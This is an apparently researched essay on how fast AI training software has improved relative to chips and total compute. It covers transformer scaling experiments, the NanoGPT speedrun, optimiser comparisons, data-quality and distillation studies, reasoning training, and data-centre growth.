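The compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so estimates of yearly software progress may partly reflect this growth. A university laboratory with a fixed compute budget would have seen slower progress, because it would have gained from the small improvements but little from the increase in the transformer's advantage that comes with more compute.

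### How reliable is the extrapolation?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* overstates the evidence in treating it as conclusively shown that past progress was biased towards large training runs. By the rule of thumb, the largest transformer in the scaling experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is 65,000 times larger, so the claim relies on extrapolating the curves almost five orders of magnitude beyond the data. GPT-3, trained in 2020, used 24 times the 2023 budget.

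Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP the same, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their estimate has also changed between versions. In their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they put the gain at 6,930-fold, about twice the current total. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation they tried, so the ranking of these two above the other changes is more reliable than the total.

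The LSTM baseline is another possible source of error. It had a single layer, whereas large transformers have dozens. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, which performed worse at every size and improved more slowly with scale. That result supports using one layer in tiny models, but it does not show how best to build an LSTM a thousand times larger. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and the exponent of 0.093 is close to other published results. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

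The models in the experiments also read only 128 tokens at a time, and training propagated the LSTM's errors back through only 32. Propagating them further might have helped the LSTM, but longer texts might have helped the transformer more. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs kept up with transformers on the first tokens of a text but fell behind on later ones.

### The NanoGPT speed contest

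The NanoGPT speedrun, the public race to train a small model, provides better evidence on small improvements. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants must reach a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change almost anything except the data. The race started from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model.

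| Date | Record time | Main change since the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding |
| October 4, 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimiser |
| October 14, 2024 | 15.2 minutes | New activation function, normalised attention and other changes to the model |
| November 6, 2024 | 8.2 minutes | Extra connections that skip layers |
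| November 19, 2024 | 5.0 minutes | FlexAttention, a faster attention library |
| January 26, 2025 | 2.9 minutes | Smaller batches of text |

The table leaves out the smaller steps in between. In total, 20 improvements made training 15 times faster over this period. The largest made it 1.47 times faster, and the median only about 1.09 times. Progress was still uneven, since the five largest improvements account for nearly 60 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

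The timing was uneven too. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025 and then fell to 140 seconds within three months. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the record was 79.7 seconds by June 2026 and that an automated research system reached 77.5 seconds.

METR (2026) used an AI model to help classify the 77 records up to March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes. Contributions that METR considered shallow or moderate produced a speedup of about 21-fold, out of a total of 31-fold. That is 89 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, almost the reverse of Gundlach and colleagues' result. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted methods a factor of 3.0, and methods invented in the contest a factor of 1.6.

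The contrast is smaller than it looks. A shallow contribution to the contest can depend on deep work elsewhere. Switching to FlexAttention cut the training time by 30 percent with little effort from contestants, but only because other people had written a sophisticated library. The contest also started with a transformer, so the baseline already included the largest historical gain. Runs lasted only a few minutes, so contestants could easily miss a method that helps only at scale.

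A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but that rate includes earlier progress, because the baseline was close to a 2019 design and many early records added methods that researchers had published since then. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives a factor of about 1.6 a year. Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer FLOP. Better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1, because Karpathy's software was highly optimised to begin with.

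A rate of 1.6 a year is almost identical to the 1.58 that the same analysis derives from Gundlach and colleagues' paper for runs of about 10^18 FLOP. The two sources agree less closely for the years that both cover. Between 2019 and 2023, the ablation and scaling experiments account for a 2.85-fold gain, while the contest's average rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Some of the difference could come from tricks that work only in the contest, but Gundlach and colleagues probably also missed some useful small improvements.

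Many of the contest's gains carry over to larger models, though perhaps not in full. Jordan scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. This cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, while the same methods made the small model at least 3.4 times faster to train. Jordan agrees that some of the methods probably won't work at larger scales. Karpathy has since put many of them into nanochat, a separate training program. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says that nanochat can train a model that beats GPT-2's score across 22 tests for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. Part of that 600-fold saving comes from cheaper chips.

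### What a better optimiser is worth

Muon was the contest's clearest invention, and developers of large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Its predecessor, AdamW, adjusts the size of each parameter's change separately. Muon works on a whole table of changes at once and makes its independent directions about equally strong, so that a few don't dominate. An exact calculation would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which chips do very quickly. Jordan puts the extra running time below 2 percent. The idea came partly from mathematical theory by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse and partly from trial and error in an earlier contest on images.

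Jordan estimated that Muon needed about 1.5 times less training text than Adam, and other researchers claimed speedups of up to 2 times for various new optimisers. Many of these claims came from comparisons in which the older optimiser was poorly tuned. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

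They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers with equal care. The best new optimisers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with scale. If the decline continued, Muon would provide almost no speedup in the largest models.

Later results make that less likely. Weight decay, a standard technique that slightly shrinks the parameters at each step, seems to be part of the problem. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a rule that keeps the overall size of each parameter table constant, and Muon's advantage at 1.2 billion parameters rose from about 10 percent to 20 to 30 percent. The advantage also grew with longer training. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) describes other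 research in which an optimiser's gains disappeared when researchers adjusted the settings incorrectly for larger models, so some of the apparent decline may come from poor tuning.

Other comparisons also find moderate gains:

- *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW in models with 100 million to 4 billion parameters.
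- *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) finds a saving of 1.55 times for Muon and 2.01 times for an improved version. The scaling exponents are nearly the same for all three optimisers, so the savings should stay roughly constant as compute grows.
- *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) finds that Muon and a related optimiser, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW in models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. Their advantage is clearest with very large batches of text, where AdamW's results get worse.

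An optimizer that needs fewer tokens does not always reduce training time. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), the SOAP optimizer reached a loss of 2.791 in a model with 760 million parameters, compared with 2.847 for AdamW, but each SOAP step took 2.3 times as long.

One small improvement can also make others redundant. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by AI agents to improve the optimiser in a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps. The best agent cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, while the claimed figure for the latest human entry is 2,600. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. One of them set a record with two new components and later deleted both, because a different normalisation had made them useless. The same effect reduced Gundlach and colleagues' predicted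 gain from 21.7 to 7.9.

The optimiser studies and the contest show that once everyone uses transformers, progress comes from many modest gains, which overlap and arrive irregularly. This is consistent with the finding that the transformer produced most of the gain between 2012 and 2023, because the transformer came before the period these studies and the contest cover. The contest's rate, a factor of 1.6 a year, is well below Ho and colleagues' 2.8. Better data and savings that appear only in larger runs could account for the difference.

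### Was the transformer a scientific idea?

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), partly to make better use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. An LSTM has to finish one token before it can start the next, which leaves such a chip idle much of the time. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text together, which made training much faster. The first large transformer beat the best earlier translation systems after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

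However, a better fit with the hardware cannot explain the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. They counted FLOP, so the time a chip spends waiting does not count against the LSTM. The transformer's advantage in their experiments is in addition to any gain in utilisation, probably because the LSTM's running summary has a fixed size, however long the text is.

The transformer's compute savings and its suitability for parallel hardware reinforced each other. The savings become very large only in very large training runs, which were practical because transformers work well on thousands of chips in parallel. An LSTM trained with the same number of FLOP would have taken far longer. The transformer was a new scientific idea, and its designers also chose it to suit the available chips. Its effect on AI progress depended on both.

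It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to attention. Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM with the whole transformer, which combined attention with other recent inventions such as layer normalisation and connections that skip layers. They also left out newer recurrent networks such as xLSTM, which changes the LSTM so that much of its training can run in parallel. If such networks improve as quickly with scale as transformers do, attention was only one of several ways to get the steeper curve.

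## How much of the gain comes from data and later training stages?

The changes to model designs and optimisers seem too small to explain the highest estimates of software progress. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares GPT-2, from early 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If software had become 10 times as efficient each year, V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. V3 has a mixture of experts and newer forms of attention and position encoding, but both models are transformers that predict the next token.

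Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's savings grow with compute, which may be part of the answer. Ho thinks better data is at least as important. That explanation also fits recent progress better, because models improved in the year before he wrote (February 2026) without much growth in training compute.

### Millidge's argument

According to Ho, Beren Millidge (2025) makes the best case for data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Millidge argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from the text and tasks that developers train models on.

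Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model series from Alibaba, which he says has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge doubts that a model trained on Llama 2's data could match it with any realistic amount of extra compute. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of text written by AI models, known as synthetic text. This included mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions similar to those in benchmarks. Millidge suggests that Llama 2 probably knows more about untested subjects, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

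He also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Developers also buy reinforcement learning environments, such as near-exact copies of shopping websites where a model can practise tasks. This spending suggests that developers value the data highly, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

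Millidge presents his argument as a judgement from experience and gives no measurements. He suggests training a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture on data from each year, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

### A test of old and new data

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a similar experiment in 2026, which they describe in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models using combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

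At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and newer model recipes a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the progress.

The split between data and model is less certain than it looks. Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, which is only about 15-fold over six years. If they measured each gain with the other component still at its 2019 version, the split depends on which component is updated first. Updating the data first would give 12-fold for data and 1.25-fold for the model, while updating the model first would give 3.7-fold for the model and 4-fold for data.

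The experiment also leaves out much of what model research achieved. Patel and Han point out that many design changes made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory. Those benefits have little value at 10^19 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 330,000 times as much compute.

### How large are the gains from better data?

Other experiments change only the data:

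- Researchers at Apple, in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), selected web pages that resembled benchmark questions. They trained more than 500 models with up to about 10^22 FLOP.
- DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, had a language model rewrite web pages in clearer or more useful formats for *BeyondWeb* (2025). It tested the result on models with up to 8 billion parameters.
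- Meta trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), to compare web text with rephrased text and AI-written textbooks.

| Source | New data | Compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Pages similar to benchmark questions | Unfiltered pool of web text | 4.7 times |
| Apple | Same | Strong existing filters | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
| DatologyAI | Rewritten web pages | Lightly filtered web text | 7.7 times |
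| DatologyAI | Same | Best competing synthetic data | 2.7 times |
| Meta | One-third rephrased text, two-thirds web text | Web text alone | 5 to 10 times |

The savings are mostly a factor of 2 to 3 compared with good existing data, and larger compared with raw or lightly filtered web text. DatologyAI's figures count only training tokens, so they leave out the compute used to rewrite the pages. Synthetic text has to be mixed with other data to help. In Meta's experiments, training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook-style text alone gave worse results on many subjects.

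The saving also depends heavily on the test. Apple's method saved 10.4 times the compute on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 times on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Models trained on data selected for ten popular benchmarks averaged 66.5 percent on them, compared with 64.8 percent for models trained on data from an existing filter. On 39 other benchmarks, they scored lower than the models trained with the existing filter, at 44.2 percent compared with 46.3. An estimate of software progress based only on the ten popular benchmarks would count this change as a gain.

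In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach draws a more moderate conclusion than Millidge. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web text, while OpenAI had probably used about 100 billion tokens. But OpenAI seems to have shown GPT-2 the same text about ten times, so a larger collection of equally good text would also have helped. Gundlach guesses that data quality alone saved a factor of 2 to 4, and that quality and better use of data together saved a factor of around 10 or more at some scales. He finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

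### Do the gains last as models grow?

Some benefits of better data shrink with scale, unlike the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of the sample. Filtering helped small models, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained for long enough on the unfiltered text. Large models could even learn from pages whose words had been shuffled.

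Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter could become the best choice for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl at about 10^30 FLOP. That is thousands of times the compute of the largest runs of 2025, so filters are still useful, but developers should loosen them as compute grows. The Apple researchers similarly found that keeping the top 3 percent of the text was best at 10^20 FLOP and predicted that keeping 30 percent would be best at 10^23. Patel and Han's factor of 12 may therefore be too high for large models.

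*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data that improves a model's final result from data that only gets it to the same result sooner. In the paper's theory and experiments, better data selection produces a lasting gain only when it corrects a mismatch between the training data and the target task. When the mix of subjects already matched the test, the best of five methods for adjusting the mix lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 19.71 to 19.66. This supports Millidge's emphasis on material aimed at particular tasks. A developer who wants a model to write code can make a lasting gain by switching from general web pages to code, but would gain much less by adjusting the mix of text that already suits the purpose.

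### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation can make software progress look faster than it is, because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller "student" model. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and other developers distilled it into DistilBERT a year later, according to Quanta Magazine. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's ability with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. That looks like a more than 30-fold reduction in compute if BERT's own training is left out.

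The 3 percent seems to come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, rather than with BERT itself. According to *DistilBERT*, an explanation of the original paper, DistilBERT took about 90 hours on 8 chips, or 720 chip-hours. The paper compared this with RoBERTa, which took a day on 1,024 chips, or 24,576 chip-hours, so DistilBERT used 2.9 percent as many. The 97 percent refers to results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that does not cover every ability.

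Even if the student needed only 3 percent of its teacher's compute, training both would take 103 percent, so distillation would save nothing on the first model of that quality. If ten developers each distilled a student from the same teacher, the total would be 130 percent of the teacher's compute, or 13 percent per student. The 3 percent figure is right for a developer who can use an existing teacher for free, but it does not measure how efficiently the whole field can create a new ability. The same problem applies to synthetic text written by a larger model.

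Distillation may also explain why followers catch up quickly. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that competitors can collect a model's outputs through its public interface but can't see its training settings or design. If hidden methods produced most of the progress, he would expect catching up to be harder. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, because followers also learn from published methods. Distillation can't explain all of the measured progress, because Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast rates.

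### What was reasoning training worth?

Post-training produced the largest recent change in models' abilities. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated its value in terms of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models without reasoning training. They then used the curve to find how much compute such a model would need to match o1's score, and divided that by the estimated compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely base model.

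On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the gain was about 9. Estimates across several models and three science and mathematics tests ranged from 1 to 100, centred on about 10. Ho and Berg assume that the reasoning models took less than 20 percent more training compute than their base models.

Some of the gain comes from models thinking longer when they answer. Ho and Berg compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude, assuming that 3.7 Sonnet was essentially 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would split into two factors of roughly 3. With extended thinking on, 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which makes inference more expensive.

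Reasoning models also did better on most other benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, though about 10 percent showed essentially no improvement. The gains were small in creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. Work on these tasks is harder to check automatically than work in mathematics, which may be why reinforcement learning helped less.

The estimate could also be too low. OpenAI's later base models probably had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates how much compute alone raises scores. This makes the extra compute needed to match o1's score look smaller than it is.

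### Why published rates hardly capture post-training

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, because it measures how well models predict text. Later studies use benchmark scores, which reflect some of the benefit of post-training, but companies rarely publish how much compute post-training took. Ho knows of one direct estimate, Anthropic's factor of 3 per year, which the company calls informal and does not explain.

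The missing data matter more as developers move compute between stages. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. A study that counted only pretraining compute would attribute all of the improvement from the extra post-training to better software.

### Was reasoning training a breakthrough?

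Reasoning training combined older methods. PPO, which DeepSeek simplified into GRPO, dates from 2017, and programs had long learned from rewards based on automatic checks. Millidge thinks reasoning training began to work partly because pretraining had improved. A model learns from such rewards only if it sometimes finds a correct answer, and better base models did so often enough to learn. Ho similarly suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time with GPT-2.

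Patel describes this training as a way of producing synthetic data. The model writes many answers, a checker identifies the good ones, and the model learns to produce more like them. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* raises the question of whether reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that the base model already had. If so, the gains might run out soon.

On balance, reasoning training was closer to a breakthrough than the improvements in data were. Developers had known about reinforcement learning for years without getting general reasoning from it, but o1 showed that rewarding correct answers at scale could produce long, useful chains of thought. Reasoning training was still a smaller conceptual step than the transformer, because it relied on a known method that worked far better than expected once base models were strong enough.

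### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes tries to separate all these sources in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised heavily in February 2026. He has never trained a language model and presents his numbers as rough impressions.

| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture of experts, optimisers | Less than 10 times since 2018, beyond the transformer |
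| Longer texts | Latent attention | Important, but he gives no number |
| Fitting the software to the chips | FlashAttention, lower precision | Possibly large, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Important, but hard to measure |
| New kinds of training and use | Reasoning, images, tools | Not really a matter of efficiency |

The tenfold figure comes from multiplying about 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and a guess of 2 for everything they left out. The product is about 9, or about 30 percent a year. Byrnes treats the transformer with well-chosen settings as a separate and much larger advance.

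Byrnes checks his breakdown against nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a model that beats GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the original cost. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to better use of the chips and 8 to better data. These multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit that total, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

Byrnes also thinks that Amodei's rate of fourfold a year involves double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and utilisation falls from 60 to 40 percent because the chips must exchange more data. Engineers then bring it back to 60 percent. The company might call this a 1.5-fold software gain, but an outsider who had already counted the extra chips at 60 percent utilisation would count the same gain twice by adding the company's figure.

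Readers raised several objections to Byrnes's tenfold figure. One listed many newer methods that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including DeepSeek's load balancing and the Muon optimiser. Gundlach replied that their study stopped in 2023. Byrnes had first estimated 3 to 5 times and raised it to 10 partly because of such comments. Another reader noted that experiments on tiny models could miss methods that help only at large scale.

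In the same list of objections, the reader cited Gopher as evidence of hidden algorithmic improvements. This DeepMind model from 2021 used roughly a tenth of the compute to reach the same HellaSwag scores as two model families from 2023, apparently without distillation or synthetic text. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books as the other developers. Both explanations are possible, because the models differed in data as well as methods.

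A more basic objection is that data and algorithms are not always separate categories. One reader argued that synthetic data should count as an algorithmic improvement when a better algorithm produces it, as when the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself. Reasoning training also gave value to new practice tasks that would have been useless without it. In such cases the data and the algorithm produce the gain together, so no experiment can assign a fixed share to each.

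### Do the parts add up to a million?

As a rough calculation, suppose that between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, core algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 10, better data by a factor of 12, and a better balance of model size and data by a factor of 3. Including another factor of 10 for post-training, which is generous because V3 learned only partly from a reasoning model, brings the total to 3,600, or about a factor of 4 per year. The true total is probably lower because the gains overlap.

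Synthetic or expert-written data could close some of the gap. Patel and Han did not test either, and they may save far more on difficult mathematics and coding than better web text does on easy questions. The transformer's newer components could also close some of it if they help more in large runs than in small ones. But the calculation falls short of a million by a factor of almost 300, so progress more likely averaged less than 10 times a year over the whole period. Ho meant that rate for recent models and says he is unsure how fast software improved before post-training took off.

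## Do software gains outpace hardware?

Software has become more efficient much faster than chips have, even at the cautious estimate of a threefold gain each year. It is less clear whether software gains have also outpaced total training compute, which has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year because developers buy more and better chips and run them for longer. Software and hardware also depend on each other, so any division of the credit is partly a convention.

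### Software and chip quality

The usual measure of chip progress is price-performance, the calculating speed that a dollar of chips buys. Epoch AI estimates that it rose by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. The estimate covers 24 chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each.

Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending. Three years is a short period for a trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much speed, which also works out to 49 percent a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview updated in November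 2026, gives a slower long-run trend of 32 percent a year since the early 2010s, or a doubling about every 2.5 years.

Chip prices also include the seller's profit, so a company that designs its own chips can get cheaper compute without any technical advance. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e provides 5.9 times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer GB300 provides only 2.3 times as much. The TPU figure uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but the GB300 figure includes Nvidia's margin.

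The 49 percent figure leaves out gains from shorter number formats, such as the speedup DeepSeek sought with 8-bit training. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that can do either 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second gets the same score for both.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), chips were on average 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. Speed at 32 bits doubled about every 2.3 years, so an 8-fold gain equals about seven years of progress at that rate. Halving the bits only doubles the speed, and much of the rest of the 8-fold gain came from circuits designed to multiply tables of numbers.

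At 32 bits, chip speed grew by a factor of about 1.35 a year. Epoch AI's overview gives a factor of 1.6 a year since 2015 for machine-learning performance, which seems to include the newer number formats. On these figures, the formats and special circuits added a factor of about 1.2 a year, a little over a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI has also estimated that raw speed grew only 20 percent a year, which would raise the share from formats and circuits to about 60 percent.

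Developers had probably captured most of the easy gains from shorter number formats by 2025. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to shrink further. Each new format also needs software support, and Epoch AI found that earlier formats took three to four years to be widely adopted.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar rate to price-performance. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. The 2026 overview repeats the 40 percent figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29 percent a year. Its example of two Nvidia chips released four years apart, the A100 and the B200, implies 32 percent a year.

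| Kind of progress | Yearly factor | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip energy efficiency | 1.3 to 1.4 | 4 to 5 times |
| Chip price-performance | 1.3 to 1.5 | 4 to 7 times |
| Software, pretraining only | about 3 | about 240 times |
| Software, all training (Ho's guess for recent years) | about 10 | 100,000 times |

Software improves much faster than hardware, and counting the shorter number formats as hardware progress barely changes the result. Halving the number of bits two or three times in a decade adds at most a factor of 1.23 a year, which would raise hardware progress from a factor of 1.49 a year to about 1.8. Hardware would match software only if software progress were also about 1.8 a year, the bottom of the 95 percent interval in the preprint by Ho and colleagues.

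These chip figures refer to peak speed, which can overstate or understate real gains. Up to 2023, memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubled only about every four years, so chips increasingly had to wait for data. More recently, memory and communication seem to have improved faster than calculation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also counts memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit calculating capacity grew 2.6-fold. For running agents, peak speed therefore understated the year's gain by a factor of about 1.8.

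### Algorithms and Moore's law in other fields

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is equivalent to growing 1.41-fold a year. Outside AI, some algorithms have improved faster than this and others have hardly improved at all. Of the several studies that Ho and colleagues review, the broadest is Sherry and Thompson (2021), which covers more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems with about a million items, 30 to 43 percent of the families improved faster than hardware.

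Algorithms mattered more on larger problems, because the best new ones make the work grow more slowly as the problem gets larger. A simple way to sort a list compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps for n items. A better way takes about n × log₂ n steps, which is about 100 times fewer for a list of 1,000 items and 50,000 times fewer for a list of a million. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows in a similar way.

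Some of the best records of software gains are for solvers, programs that find the best plan under a set of constraints. Bixby found that one solver for linear problems became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, and judged algorithms as important as hardware. Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 and 2020, a period in which hardware became 20 times faster. Better algorithms made the solvers 9 times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on harder ones in which some quantities must be whole numbers, so algorithms outpaced hardware only on the harder problems.

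Fichte, Hecher and Szeider directly compared software and hardware gains for programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. They ran 2019 programs on 1999 computers, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better software helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

Across these fields, better algorithms have often had the same effect as doubling the available compute every one to two years. Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models, a doubling about every eight months, is unusually fast, but estimates for computer vision and for programs that learn to play video games overlap with it.

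### Software and total training compute

Training compute for notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. (The regression published with that figure gives 4.7, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 5.2.) Epoch AI found similar rates for other groups of models. Growth among the ten largest models of the time slowed to a factor of about 4.2 a year after 2018, and training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

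Better chips explain only a small part of this. If chips improve 1.4 times a year, everything else together must grow 4.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.1 times. Epoch AI measured the parts separately for the largest models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Approximate share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27 percent |
| More chips | 1.69 | 40 percent |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 33 percent |

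These factors multiply to 3.6, while the direct measurement for the same group of models is 4.2. The two differ because some models lack data for one or more components. Better utilisation may have added a factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models have utilisation figures.

Splitting the growth in training compute into spending and compute per dollar gives spending a larger role, because longer runs also cost more. On Epoch AI's dashboard, training cost grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and training compute by a factor of 5. The compute that a dollar buys therefore grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which is close to the measured progress in chips. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth in compute.

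Longer training runs can't add much more to compute growth. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If current trends continue, training runs for the largest language models will reach that limit around 2027 (estimated range 2025 to 2029). Developers would then have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

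Compute has therefore grown faster than the best-supported rate of software progress for pretraining, about 3, but more slowly than Ho's guess of 10 for all training.

### Is compute still growing as fast?

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record computing capacity of a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same calculating speed.

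| Date | Largest known AI data centre | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |

The November figure comes from Epoch AI's dashboard. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for electrical power at a single site doubled only every ten months, or grew 2.3-fold a year. Capacity per unit of power thus grew about 1.4-fold a year, as expected if chips became 40 percent more energy-efficient each year.

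Colossus 2, owned by SpaceX's AI division, is large enough to continue the trend in training compute. Using the whole site for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation would provide about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP. That is nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest model in its data for 2025, and close to the increase expected from fivefold yearly growth over the 16 months between Grok 4 and Colossus 2. But several companies share the site, so a single run of that size is unlikely there.

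The total supply of chips has grown more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after rising roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

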